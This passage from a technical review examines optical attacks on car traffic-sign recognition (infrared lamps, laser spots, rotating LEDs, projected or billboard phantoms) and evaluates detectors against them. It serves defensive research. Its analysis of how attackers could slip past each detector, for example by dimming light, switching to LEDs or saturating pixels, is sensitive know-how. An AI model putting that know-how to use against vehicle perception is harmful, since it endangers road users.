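Most cameras then apply a colour matrix, which mixes the three channels to make colours look natural. Adimec's *How does IR light influence camera color reproduction?* shows that without an infrared filter, adjusting the white balance and the matrix brings red and blue test patches closer to what people see, but the extreme matrix values add a lot of colour noise. Camera software may also treat two versions of one sensor differently. In *ipa*, a software patch for Raspberry Pi cameras, Hollinghurst (2023) added separate tuning files for IMX708 modules with and without an infrared filter. A software update could therefore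 invalidate a calibration that was correct when the car left the factory.

Calibrating the complete camera would be safer than relying on the sensor's data sheet. An engineer could photograph infrared sources of several wavelengths by day, under street lamps and in the dark, and record which colour channels have the highest values. A single rule may not work in all these conditions. On the OnSemi camera that Sato and colleagues used outdoors, the laser spot was orange in bright light and purple in dim light. One of the orange tones has red, green and blue values of 255, 178 and 102, so blue is the lowest, while one of the purple tones has values of 207, 159 and 255, so green is the lowest. The rule of Kühr and colleagues would therefore suit this camera at night but not by day.

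The infrared lamp used by Zimmer and colleagues raised red the most, so it meets the red condition. But the detector misses the light if blue rises no more than green. Dropping the blue condition would fix this but cause a bigger problem, because every saturated brake light and yellowish lamp would then cause an alarm.

Some car cameras do not measure green at all. Wang and colleagues describe the front and side cameras of the Tesla Model 3 as having red, clear and blue photosites, whereas Electrek's table lists no blue ones. On a camera with red, clear and blue photosites, software can estimate green by subtracting red and blue from the clear value. If infrared light adds δ to every photosite, where δ is now the added light and not the detector's tolerance, the estimate becomes

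$$(R_0+G_0+B_0+\delta) - (R_0+\delta) - (B_0+\delta) = G_0 - \delta$$

The infrared light lowers the estimated green, which should make the magenta stronger and easier to detect. But clear photosites collect the most light, so they saturate first. Around an ordinary white lamp, the clear value may reach its maximum before red and blue do. The estimated green is then too low, and the lamp gets a magenta halo too unless the camera software corrects the error.

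### Infrared light that does not saturate

The detector only examines regions where all three channels are nearly full, and the film-projection and laser-reflection attacks don't necessarily produce such regions. Zimmer and colleagues model their lamp as adding a fraction of the pixel's visible red value to each channel, with the largest fraction for red. Suppose, for illustration, that the fractions are 0.4 for red and 0.2 for green and blue. A red sign pixel of (180, 30, 30) then becomes (252, 66, 66). Only its red channel is nearly full, so the detector doesn't examine it. White parts of a sign saturate more easily, but all three channels must still reach the threshold at once.

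Sato and colleagues tested a laser spot in which more than half of the pixels were saturated. It fooled all their two-stage classifiers, and on the stop sign it could be smaller, averaging 17.5 cm across instead of 21.25 cm. However, their standard attack uses as little power as possible and succeeded just as often indoors. An attacker who knows how the detector works could also dim the light until no region saturates.

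## Detecting the grain of laser light

Sato and colleagues' speckle detector can find infrared light too weak to saturate the sensor. It checks for the false colour of their laser-reflection attack and for speckle, the random grain that laser light leaves on a rough surface.

### How speckle forms

Although a traffic sign looks smooth, the height of its surface varies by more than a wavelength of light. Laser light scattered from neighbouring spots on the sign therefore travels slightly different distances to the same point in the camera image. Because the waves started out in step, these differences randomly make that point bright or dark.

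In the ideal case, the share of points brighter than $I$ is $e^{-I/\bar I}$, where $\bar I$ is the average brightness. About 63% of the points are darker than average, and about 5% are more than three times as bright. The usual measure of this unevenness is the speckle contrast $K$, the standard deviation of the brightness divided by its mean, which equals 1 in the ideal case. *Optimizing the precision of laser speckle contrast imaging* (González Olmos, Zilpelwar and colleagues, 2023), a study of speckle in medical images of blood flow, puts the maximum contrast for unpolarised light at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

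Daylight weakens the grain further because it adds an even background. If the laser supplies a third of the light the camera receives from the spot, a contrast of 0.71 drops to 0.24.

### Grain size and distance

An equation in *Programmable scanning diffuse speckle contrast imaging of cerebral blood flow* gives the width $s$ of a grain on the sensor:

$$s = 2.44\,(1+M)\,\lambda N$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $N$ is the lens's f-number (its focal length divided by the width of its aperture), and $M$ is the magnification (the size of the image on the sensor divided by the size of the object). For a car camera, $M$ is almost zero. For example, through a 6 mm lens, a stop sign 75 cm wide and 12 m away makes an image less than half a millimetre wide. The grain size on the sensor therefore depends on the wavelength and the aperture, and hardly at all on distance.

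With a 780 nm laser and an aperture of f/2, a grain is 3.8 micrometres (µm) wide. The OnSemi camera that Sato and colleagues used has a 6 mm lens, a 60-degree field of view and 1,920 columns of pixels, which implies pixels about 3.6 µm wide. They do not report the aperture, but at f/2 each grain would cover roughly one pixel.

That is close to the limit. When several grains fall on one pixel, the pixel records their average, and the contrast decreases with the square root of their number, as *RheoSpeckle* (2016) explains. In that paper's measurements, contrast was highest when a grain was 4.5 pixels wide. A wide aperture helps a camera at night but makes the grains smaller. At f/1.4, nearly two grains share a pixel, which reduces the contrast by about a quarter.

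As the camera moves farther away, the laser spot contains fewer grains, though they stay the same size in the image. A spot 20 cm across contains about 540 grains when the camera is 12 m away, but only about 30 at 50 m. With so few grains, the measured contrast can differ considerably from its expected value, as *Windowed defocused photographic speckle vibration measurement* (2014) also describes. In simulations by González Olmos and colleagues, the error was 9 to 22%, depending on the grain size, in a window of 7 by 7 pixels, which is about the size of the 20 cm spot in the image at 50 m. The error was only 1 to 5% in a window of 50 by 50 pixels, which the spot would fill at 7 m.

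The sign's own design probably causes more trouble at long range. At 50 m, the stop sign is only 25 pixels wide, and a letter stroke 4 cm wide covers little more than one pixel. The lettering is then about as fine as the speckle, so software can no longer tell the two apart by size.

### Telling fine detail from coarse detail

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A row of pixels with the values 100, 104, 108, 112 and 116 has a low spatial frequency, while a row with the values 50, 190, 70, 210 and 50 has a high one.

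A Gaussian filter separates the two by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, in which the nearest pixels count most. This removes fine detail and leaves coarse detail almost unchanged, so subtracting the smoothed image from the original leaves only the fine detail. The table shows this for a very small filter, which adds half of a pixel's own value to a quarter of each neighbour's.

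| Row | Pixel values | Middle three values after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle shading | 100, 104, 108, 112, 116 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Edge of a letter | 30, 30, 30, 230, 230 | 0, −50, +50 |
| Speckle | 50, 190, 70, 210, 50 | +65, −65, +75 |

The edge of a letter also produces large values, but only along a thin line, while speckle produces them throughout the spot. The detector has to rely on this difference and on colour.

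### The steps

1. Take the crop of the sign from the output of a sign-detection model.
2. Keep only the pixels whose colour lies in a range measured for this camera. By day, the range runs from a light orange with red, green and blue values of (255, 178, 102) to a darker one of (204, 102, 0). At night, it runs from a pale violet of (207, 159, 255) to a pinkish purple of (218, 112, 214).
3. Apply a Gaussian filter to separate coarse detail from fine detail, and keep the fine detail.
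4. Flag the sign if more than 1% of the extracted region has high spatial frequencies.

Sato and colleagues chose 1% because ordinary sign images contain little fine detail. They do not specify the filter's width or how large a difference counts as high. It is also unclear whether the "region" is the whole crop or only the part with the right colour. In a crop of 100 by 100 pixels with 800 of the right colour, the alarm would need more than 100 pixels of fine detail if the region is the whole crop, and more than 8 if it is only the coloured part.

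The colour step is ambiguous too. If the software checked each channel separately, red would have to lie between 207 and 218 at night. Speckle varies far more than that, so most grains would fail. The team probably allowed some tolerance or compared the colours in another way.

### What the test measured

Sato and colleagues tested the detector on randomly selected images from their outdoor attack experiments, all taken with the OnSemi camera. The images show stop signs and speed limit signs.

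| Time | Attacked images flagged | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 72 of 75 (96%) | 2 of 75 (2.7%) |
| Night | 69 of 75 (92%) | 5 of 75 (6.7%) |

The paper's introduction gives a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 6.7%, but the first is for attacked images by day and the second is for benign images at night. Over all 300 images, the rates were 94% and 4.7%. Sato and colleagues' conference slides give 98% for attacked images by day, but no whole number of images out of 75 rounds to 98%, so the paper's 96% is more plausible.

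These are good results for such a simple method, and in most of its tests the detector caught a larger share of its attack than the colour-histogram detector did. But 75 images per group are too few for precise rates. The test was also easier because the colour ranges came from the same outdoor experiments as the test images, so the detector was tuned to this camera, laser and lighting. The night scenes had about 120 lux, roughly an eighth of the daytime level. At dusk the tint could lie between the two ranges, and the software would also have to decide which range to use.

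The laser stood at most 3 m from the sign in the outdoor experiments. According to the slides, the speckle deforms when the laser is farther away. The detector should tolerate this, since it does not look for a particular shape, but the test did not include deformed speckle.

No independent team appears to have repeated the test. Zimmer and colleagues left the speckle detector out of their comparison of defences, saying that the code for it and two other methods was either unpublished or could not be extended to new attacks. In *Blinded by the beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) propose a real-time defence against lasers that disrupt a car's object detection. Their attack uses a static laser that needs no continuous adjustment. Their work addresses a wider problem than a laser spot on a sign and does not replicate the speckle test.

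### Orange signs and rust

The benign images contained no orange signs, which are common at roadworks in the United States. A typical construction orange has values of about (230, 115, 0), well inside the daytime range. The sign's whole background would therefore pass the colour step, and the edges of its black lettering would then count as fine detail. In a crop of 100 by 100 pixels, just two upright strokes, each 25 pixels tall and 5 wide, have a total outline of 120 pixels, which is more than 1% of the crop. Unless the unpublished settings prevent it, the detector would raise a false alarm at nearly every orange sign with text.

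Yellow warning signs are a borderline case. A yellow of (255, 200, 0) has too much green for the daytime range, but at 85% of that brightness it becomes (217, 170, 0), which is within the range. The same sign could pass in full light and cause an alarm in the shade.

Wear and dirt matter mainly if they have the right colour. Grey mud adds texture but fails the colour step. Rust stains below a steel bolt are more of a problem, because light ones can be orange and uneven. A stop sign could also fade from red towards orange, and its white letters would supply the edges.

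A stricter test of the grain would help. The software could check whether fine detail fills a coloured area evenly, as speckle does, or follows lines, as lettering does, instead of counting the pixels that contain it. Sato and colleagues suggest colour segmentation and cross-correlation as more sophisticated methods. Cross-correlation compares an image with a stored pattern, which could work for the round outline of the spot but is unlikely to work for the grains, since their arrangement changes with the viewing position.

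### Motion, compression and saturation

The same dependence on viewing position makes speckle fade when the camera moves during an exposure. The pattern is entirely new once the lens has moved across its line of sight by the width of its aperture, which is only 3 mm for a 6 mm lens at f/2.

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a sign that stands 12 m ahead and 2 m to the side. During a night-time exposure of 10 milliseconds, the car travels 14 cm. The sideways part of this movement is about 2.3 cm, or nearly eight aperture widths, so the sensor adds up about eight unrelated patterns. The contrast of $n$ such patterns added together is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original, as *Demystifying speckle field quantitative phase microscopy* (2021) notes. In this example, about 36% of the contrast remains. At 13 km/h, the highest speed in Sato and colleagues' experiments, about 70% would remain.

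Blur should therefore be worse in normal traffic than in the test. A daytime exposure of 1 millisecond would preserve most of the grain even at 50 km/h. The detector would have the least grain to analyze at night, when infrared attacks are otherwise easiest.

Image compression also removes grain. Common image and video formats save space by discarding the finest detail first, and many store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Strong compression could erase the speckle, causing missed attacks, and add faint ripples around letters, causing false alarms. Noise reduction in the camera and shrinking the image have a similar smoothing effect. The classifiers in the attack tests worked on images of only 60 by 60 pixels, so a detector should examine the crop before the software resizes it.

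A stronger laser can defeat both parts of the detector by saturating pixels, which turns them uniformly white, so they show no grain and fail the colour step. González Olmos and colleagues found that errors in measured contrast grew rapidly once the average brightness exceeded about 40% of the sensor's maximum. The brightest speckle grains saturate well before the average brightness reaches that maximum. The colour-histogram detector might catch the saturated version of the laser-reflection attack if the halo has the right tint, but neither team tested that combination.

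### Why lamps and LEDs leave no strong grain

The waves from an LED or a filament lamp are out of step with one another. An LED emits a band of wavelengths from many independent points on its chip, and each combination of wavelength and point produces its own speckle pattern on the sign. The camera records the sum of these patterns, in which the bright grains of one fill the dark grains of another. With 10,000 unrelated patterns, the contrast falls to 1%. At a pixel value of 150, that is a variation of 1.5 levels, which is easily lost in the sensor's noise.

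Zimmer and colleagues argue that the speckle detector does not apply to their film-projection attack because it uses an infrared lamp. They are right that the lamp's light lacks the grain of laser light, but the detector measures fine detail in a chosen colour, which can include the edges of the printed squares. For their physical tests, they designed the patterns on images of 224 by 224 pixels, with squares 14 pixels wide. The outline of one square is 56 pixels long, so the outlines of nine separate squares with sharp edges would cover more than 1% of the image. The detector might flag this attack if its colour range were adjusted to the lamp's reddish tint, though it would probably also flag the lettering on red signs.

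The rotating-LED attack leaves even less to detect, because its light does not scatter off the sign first. Kühr and colleagues chose LEDs over laser diodes because lasers can harm people's eyes and may be expensive. An attacker could make the same choice for the same reasons and avoid the speckle detector without knowing it exists.

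## Counting unexpected shapes on a sign

The film-projection attack by Zimmer and colleagues covers the sign with small squares, and they designed the shape-count detector to identify the attack by these extra shapes. The software divides the image of the sign into segments, counts them and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

The method does not look for a particular tint, so it needs no colour calibration for each camera. It might also detect a busy pattern from a visible-light projector, which an infrared filter would let through, but the team tested it only on infrared light.

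### From a grid of points to a count

Segmentation divides an image into regions of pixels that belong together, such as a letter, a whole sign or a patch of sky. The software describes each region with a mask, the set of pixels in that region.

The detector uses an existing neural network for this. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, trained it on more than a billion masks from 11 million photographs, so that it can outline things it has no name for. It takes an image and a prompt, such as a single point, and returns the region around that point. Segmenting a whole image takes five steps:

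1. A large image encoder turns the image into a numerical description of its content. This happens once per image.
2. The software lays a grid of 32 by 32 points over the image.
3. For each point, a much smaller part of the network proposes several masks, because a point on a letter also lies on the word and on the sign.
4. The software drops masks in which the network has little confidence. It also drops masks that change noticeably when the cutoff for including a pixel moves slightly.
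5. It removes duplicates, since many points fall in the same region.

The count is the number of masks that remain. Zimmer and colleagues name the network and the size of its encoder (ViT-L) but no other settings, so they presumably used this standard procedure.

The count includes masks that lie inside other masks. An ordinary stop sign could produce nine: the whole sign, its red field, its white rim, four letters, and the areas enclosed by the O and the P.

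The attack adds many more shapes. For the physical tests, the team divided the image into a 16 by 16 grid of squares, each either lit with infrared or left plain. If 64 of the 256 squares are plain and randomly placed, about 22 of them share no side with another plain square, so each has its own closed outline. If 192 are plain, most of them merge, but about 22 of the lit squares between them are isolated. A real pattern adds somewhat fewer shapes because the corners of the image lie outside the sign, but squares that cross a letter can add more by cutting it into several pieces.

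### Results from a parked camera and a moving car

Zimmer and colleagues ran the detector on photographs from their own attack tests and chose a separate threshold for each setting.

| | Static camera | Moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Benign images | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Threshold | 22 | 9 |
| Benign images passed | 100% | 96.63% |
| Remaining attack success | 2.05% | 25.3% |
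| F1 score | 99% | 85% |

"Remaining attack success" here means the share of attacked images that the detector misses, whether or not the classifier misreads them. This is confirmed by Zimmer and colleagues' conference slides, which list true positive rates of 98% and 75%. The slides also list a false positive rate of about 0% for both settings, but the paper's figure for the moving car implies 3.4%.

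The static result is very good and hardly varied between indoor and outdoor images, but the test included only 54 benign images. Even if these were all unrelated, a detector with an actual false positive rate of 5% would have about a 6% chance of raising no alarm on any of them.

The result for the moving car is much weaker, and it matters more for driving. The attack succeeded in about 90% of frames on average in the driving tests. If it succeeded at the same rate in the 1,158 images, between 15% and 25% of them were both misread and unflagged. The paper ranks the detector well ahead of smoothing and adversarial training, but those defences were tested on simulated attacks and the detector on photographs.

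### What the F1 score measures

The F1 score combines hits, false alarms and misses into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

It equals 1 for a perfect detector. For the moving car, the percentages correspond to about 865 hits and 293 misses among the attacked images, and about 16 false alarms among the benign ones. This gives

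$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 865}{2 \times 865 + 16 + 293} = \frac{1730}{2039} \approx 0.85$$

which matches the published score.

The shape-count detector's F1 score of 85% for the moving car is only slightly higher than the 83% that a detector would get by flagging every image, with 1,158 hits, 476 false alarms and no misses. In the static test, flagging every image would score 94%. These scores are high because attacked images outnumber benign ones in both sets, and because the F1 formula leaves out benign images that are correctly passed. With 10,000 benign images and the same two error rates, the shape-count detector's score for the moving car would fall from 85% to 73%. The two error rates are therefore a better guide to its quality than the F1 score.

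### Why the threshold changes

Zimmer and colleagues attribute the weaker result to frames taken from as far as 30 m away, in which the sign is small and hard to segment. In the static tests, the camera was only 4 to 9 m from the sign.

On the OnSemi camera described earlier, a stop sign 75 cm wide appears about 310 pixels wide from 4 m away, and each projected square about 20 pixels wide. From 30 m, the sign is about 42 pixels wide and each square less than 3. Motion blur can smear the remaining detail, and enlarging the image before segmentation does not restore what was lost.

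The classifier can still be at risk at that distance. When designing the patterns, the team allowed for signs as small as 18 by 18 pixels, the smallest the network could read correctly. At that size, a square would be about one pixel wide, too small to segment reliably, but the light could still change the overall colours and shading that the classifier uses.

A threshold of 9 is probably a poor compromise even within the driving test, because each video includes both distant and close views. An attacked sign may pass as clean from far away because few segments are visible. The same sign without an attack may exceed 9 segments up close because its letters and rim are sharp. This is a guess, since the paper does not break down the errors by distance.

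A deployed system would need a rule for choosing the threshold. The width of the sign in pixels, which the software already has from the box around the sign, would be a better basis than the car's speed, because a car can be stationary at a junction 30 m from a sign, where the sign still appears small. Engineers could measure the usual counts for each width and set the threshold slightly above them, with a correction for blur. Waiting for a close, sharp view is simpler, but it uses up the distance that the car may need for braking.

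### Choosing the threshold on the test images

The published rates may also be too favourable because Zimmer and colleagues chose both thresholds on the images they used to measure performance. Neither their paper nor the instructions for their public code describe a separate set of test images kept aside until the detector was finished. The instructions describe a single experiment that segments the team's photographs and plots the results.

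This probably inflates the figures only a little. The team fitted one whole number per setting, which allows far less overfitting than training a neural network would. More photographs of the same signs in the same places would likely give similar rates.

New signs are a more serious concern. The physical tests used one representative sign change for each of the five attack goals, so the images can show only a few sign types. A convincing test would fit the threshold on some sign types and locations, then measure the rates on others.

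The team has published 100 photographs that would allow a small check of this kind. They show signs from up to 7 m away, including a no-entry sign and a turn-right sign on real streets. In half of them, an infrared lamp without a printed pattern lights the sign. The other half have no attack light, so any alarm would be false.

### Busy signs, graffiti and shadows

A high count indicates a busy image, but not necessarily an attack. Shen, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity in Complexity*, used the same segmentation network to study visual complexity in six collections of everyday scenes and art. A simple formula based on the number of segments and the number of kinds of object explained complexity well. The shape-count detector uses only the number of segments, and it has no information about how complex a particular sign should be.

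Signs with a lot of text are the most obvious problem. A European speed limit sign has two or three digits, but an American one that reads "SPEED LIMIT 45" has twelve letters and digits. If each becomes a segment, the characters alone exceed the moving-car threshold, even without the sign's border or background. The team simulated attacks on American signs but did not report segment counts for them.

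Comparing the count with the usual count for that type of sign would be fairer. However, the software would have to get the type from the classifier, which the attacker is trying to fool. If the classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the software would apply the threshold for speed limit signs.

Graffiti adds a segment for each separate stroke or sticker and can split letters. The stop sign with nine segments would need 14 more to exceed the static threshold of 22, but only one more to exceed the threshold of 9. An alarm would sometimes be useful, since paint and stickers can also mislead a classifier, but the car would raise it every time it passed that sign.

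Sunlight through leaves is the natural pattern most like the film projection, because it too puts scattered patches of brighter and darker light on a sign. Its effect on the count should depend on how far the leaves are from the sign. Because the sun is a disc rather than a point, the edge of a shadow blurs by nearly 1 cm for every metre between the leaf and the sign. On a sign 60 cm wide, a projected square measures just under 4 cm. Leaves 4 m away therefore cast shadows with blurred edges about as wide as a square, and the network would probably miss many of them or drop their unstable masks. Leaves within a metre cast much sharper patches, which could raise the count.

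Zimmer and colleagues report no tests on graffiti, leaf shadows or signs with many symbols, so the 3.4% false positive rate may not hold for those cases.

### One large disc adds too few shapes

The detector can also miss an attack with a simple shape, such as the disc of the laser-reflection or rotating-LED attack. A disc adds one segment, perhaps another for its coloured fringe, and a few more where its edge cuts through letters. A saturated disc can even lower the count, because it hides whatever lies behind it. For example, a disc that covers two digits removes two segments and adds one.

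Kühr and colleagues also simulated a version with six wedges, which would add about six segments. That could push a plain sign past the threshold of 9, but usually not past the threshold of 22. Lowering the static threshold far enough to catch a single disc would cause false alarms on ordinary signs.

Neither team tested the shape-count detector on the laser or the spinning arm. Judging by the shapes alone, it would be a poor defence against both, so a car without an infrared filter would need more than one detector to cover the three attacks. Each detector would add its own false alarms.

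### The computing cost

The shape-count detector needs far more computing power than the other two, which only compare and filter pixel values. Mintun and colleagues report that once the image encoder has finished, the rest of the network takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor in a web browser. At that speed, running 1,024 prompts one after another would take about 51 seconds. A graphics processor is much faster because it can handle many prompts at once.

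Zimmer and colleagues do not give a running time per image or any figures for a car's computer, but they estimate that the full test of their detector takes 48 hours on an ordinary processor. If that covers all 2,088 images, each image takes about 83 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 30 m to a sign in about two seconds, so the software would have to run roughly 40 times faster just to check each sign once.

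An easy way to reduce computation is to use a grid of 16 by 16 points, which needs only a quarter as many prompts as the full grid. The full grid is wasteful on a distant sign anyway, because it places a point every 1.3 pixels on a crop 42 pixels wide. The software could also check one or two frames per sign instead of every frame.

A lighter network would save more. MobileSAM (2023) replaces the large image encoder with a small one, and EdgeTAM (2025) is a related model designed to run on phones. Either model may merge regions that the original separates, or overlook the smallest squares, so the thresholds of 22 and 9 would no longer apply. Engineers would have to measure the counts for ordinary and attacked signs again.

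## Checking whether the light fits the scene

Some detectors check whether a sign or a light could physically be where it appears, using clues such as a missing post or bricks showing through the sign. These clues can reveal a complete stop sign projected onto a brick wall in red and white. The detectors described so far would miss it because it has no false colour, laser grain or extra shapes, and an infrared-cut filter would let its light through.

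Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), call such an image a phantom. Unlike the three infrared teams, they tested commercial products. A Tesla Model X on cruise control slowed from 29 to 23 km/h for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and a Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers, reported a projected road sign as real. In a sense the software made no mistake, since the projections did show a person and a sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which describes an attack with projected lane markings, also makes the point that phantoms exploit what a model is meant to do.

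### Four networks and a combiner

Nassi and colleagues' detector, GhostBusters, runs after the software has found a sign. Its four small neural networks each receive a different version of the image.

| Network | Input | Typical sign of a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out | A place where no sign would stand, such as the middle of the road |
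| Surface | A close crop of the sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The same crop, with only the highest of the three colour values at each pixel | Brightness that does not suit a painted sign |
| Depth | The movement of each pixel since the previous frame | A sign that moves exactly like the wall behind it |

A patent application for this design, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), gives an example in which the context crop covers a ninth of the frame. The software shrinks this crop to 128 by 128 pixels and blanks a 45-by-45-pixel box in the middle, so that the network's output depends only on the surroundings.

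The depth network needs only one camera because the car is moving. When a car drives straight ahead, a point at distance $Z$ that appears $x$ pixels from the centre of the image shifts outwards by about

$$\Delta x \approx \frac{x\,s}{Z}$$

where $s$ is the distance the car travels between frames. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, $s$ is 46 cm. A sign 20 m away and 200 pixels from the centre therefore shifts by 4.6 pixels, while a house 60 m away in the same direction shifts by only 1.5. A real sign on a post has a sharp step in movement at its edge, and a sign projected onto a wall has none.

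A fifth network, the combiner, makes the decision from the inner activations of the other four, which contain more information than four yes-or-no answers would. Nassi and colleagues preferred this arrangement to one large network because a single network would probably rely on the easiest clue, brightness, and miss phantoms that aren't bright.

For training data, the team recorded real signs while driving through city streets at night, then drove past phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. They trained the context network on a separate set of 20,658 road images, each with the centre blanked out. Its task was to distinguish places where a sign had stood from places where none had.

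### Accuracy and running time

GhostBusters flagged 99.4% of the phantoms without a false alarm on any real sign. A single network trained for the same task flagged 97.6%, so the committee missed a quarter as many. The team chose the detection threshold to eliminate false alarms, so their absence is less impressive than it sounds. The 5,108 test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so the phantoms were very likely on the same nine surfaces. Detecting phantoms on a new surface or in daylight would be a harder test.

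Nassi and colleagues also tried every smaller combination of the four networks. Removing any one network made the results worse, and larger committees did better with few exceptions. In 90% of the images, at least one network disagreed with the others, which suggests that they had learned different things. The benefit of the depth network may be small, however. An earlier version of the detector without it (IACR, 2020) already reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99, and the final version scored only slightly higher, at more than 0.99. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen phantom a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real sign, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

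Without the detector, between 81.2 and 99.7% of the phantoms fooled seven sign-recognition networks. The team reports that the detector cuts this success rate to 0.01% in one part of the paper and to less than 1% on average in another. If this test used the same 5,108 images, 0.01% would be about half an image, so the second figure is more believable.

The five networks in GhostBusters are tiny, with about a million parameters in total, and checking a sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The benchmark processed signs in batches of 500, which is more efficient than handling the two or three in a typical frame, but a delay several times as long would still be acceptable in a car. GhostBusters also needs far less computation than the shape-count detector.

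### A stop sign on a billboard

A digital billboard is a harder case than a wall. On a closed campus road, the team played a fast-food advertisement on a 42-inch television and inserted a stop sign in one corner for half a second. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. According to Nassi and colleagues' project page, a stop sign on a billboard had to appear for only 125 milliseconds to work, too briefly for many drivers to notice.

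GhostBusters was trained only on projected phantoms, and several of its clues are weaker for signs shown on billboards. A screen is flat, has adjustable brightness, and shows a clean sign with no bricks or leaves. The context network learned to tell places with signs from stretches of road without them, and a billboard on posts beside the road may look much like a place with a sign. Movement remains a good clue, because a stop sign in an advertisement shifts together with the rest of the advertisement. But a real sign bolted to a wall also shifts with its background, so this clue alone would cause false alarms.

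With a printed poster, software can't even use brightness as a clue that a sign is fake. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding a road sign in an ordinary print advertisement and states that commercial driver-assistance systems ignore a sign's colour and surroundings.

Size would have exposed the television. The patent application lists it as a further clue, along with viewing angle and focus. Two cameras side by side can measure the distance $Z$ to the sign, and its real width is then

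$$W = \frac{w\,Z}{f}$$

where $w$ is its width in the image and $f$ is the focal length, both in pixels. A 42-inch screen is only about 52 cm high, so a stop sign in one corner of it must be much smaller than the 75 cm of a typical real one. A roadside billboard several metres high, however, has room for a full-size sign.

A stronger test would use the car's lights. The patent application briefly suggests illuminating the object, for example with a flash. Real signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends hundreds of times more light back towards its source than white paint does. If the car brightened its headlamps for a moment, a real sign would brighten sharply, while a screen, a poster or a wall would hardly change. This difference would be easy to measure at night but much harder in daylight.

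A plausibility check also has to accept real signs that are unusual. American school buses have a folding stop sign on their side, and road workers hold stop signs. Many motorways display speed limits with LEDs, which give off light and do not look like painted metal. A detector trained on ordinary city signs could flag all of these, and a car that ignored the stop sign on a school bus would be more dangerous than one that braked for a billboard.

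### When the sign is real and only the light is false

The three infrared attacks, and visible projections onto a real sign, leave most of the scene intact. The sign stands on its post at the correct height, has the right size, and moves properly against the background. The table compares this case with the two kinds of fake sign. The last column gives expected results, because Nassi and colleagues designed and tested GhostBusters for phantoms.

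| Clue | Fake sign on a wall | Fake sign on a billboard | Real sign altered by light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Usually wrong | Wrong, but may look like a normal roadside | Normal |
| Surface | Wall shows through | Clean | Contains the attacker's pattern |
| Brightness | Often too high at night | Adjustable | Uneven |
| Movement against background | None | None | Normal |
| Size | Often wrong | Correct on a large billboard | Normal |
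| Response to the car's lamp | Weak | Weak | Strong, as for any real sign |

Only surface and brightness are still informative, and the existing networks did not learn the right patterns for either. The surface network learned to detect bricks and leaves, not a magenta disc or a grid of squares. The light network also receives no colour. In the earlier example of infrared lamp light on a red sign, its input would only rise from 180 to 252, which headlamps on a clean sign can also cause. The combiner might also reject a warning from the surface network if the context and depth networks both classify the sign as normal.

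Retraining on altered signs would help, and software could also compare the colours of different parts of the same sign. The rim and letters of a stop sign are the same white. A magenta spot tints the letters it covers and leaves the rest white, while the shadow of a branch darkens some letters without changing their colour much. This comparison would work for both visible and infrared light and would not need calibrating to the camera. It would fail if the attack light is white, and wherever the pixels saturate. As far as the papers on these attacks show, nobody has tested it against them.

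The car's lamp could be more useful here than the table suggests. Suppose a white letter has a value of 100, the attacker's light adds 90, and brightening the headlamps adds another 50. The letter measures 190 in the frame before the headlamps brighten and 240 in the frame after. Subtracting the first frame from the second leaves 50, which contains none of the attacker's light, so the difference image would show the sign as it looks in the car's own light. This works only if the attacker's light stays constant between the two frames and no pixel saturates. An infrared lamp would avoid dazzling other drivers, but it would be a poor choice here because many red inks are nearly transparent to infrared light and the sign could appear blank.

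### Looking for a glow on the road

Wang and colleagues proposed a plausibility check to detect their own attack, which uses infrared light to imitate a red traffic light. A real red traffic light casts a faint red glow on the road, and their detector checks for that glow.

1. A small neural network finds the light sources in the frame, and a colour filter keeps those that are close to red.
2. An object detector finds surfaces that could be misleading, such as car bodies, which reflect infrared light well, and excludes them.
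3. The software chooses a suitable surface, normally the road, and looks for reflections that match each light in colour and intensity.
4. If a light has no matching reflection, the software alerts the driver.

The team based this on an experiment with a white and a green wall. Their camera recorded visible magenta light reflected from both walls, and the colour of the reflection depended on the wall. It recorded no reflected light from an 850 nm source. They conclude that most surfaces absorb infrared light more strongly than visible light. That is doubtful as a general rule, since the laser-reflection and film-projection attacks depend on infrared light that signs reflect. The direction of the beam may matter as much as absorption, because an attacker who aims a narrow beam at a camera puts little light on the road.

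The complete detector reached an AUC of 0.82, which means that, given one attack and one genuine light, it would rank the genuine light as more suspicious almost one time in five. The first step and the filter for misleading surfaces each scored 0.99, so most of the errors must come from finding the glow and matching it to a light. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to stray light at night and the fixed thresholds used to choose a surface. They consider the detector good enough to alert a human driver, but it is far too weak for a car to ignore a red light on its own.

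Sato and colleagues reject the method altogether for traffic signs because signs do not emit light. A missing glow below a traffic light is suspicious, but signs normally cast no glow, so the check would not distinguish an attacked sign from an ordinary one. The rotating-LED attack is not a clear exception, even though its light comes from a source aimed at the camera, because a clean retroreflective sign in the headlamps can look just as bright without lighting the road below it.

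### Checks with lidar and over several frames

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it can detect the shape of a surface but not the picture on it. A real sign's retroreflective plate produces a compact patch of very strong returns, whereas a picture of a stop sign on a wall or billboard produces only the returns of the larger flat surface. Lidar is therefore a promising way to detect such fake signs.

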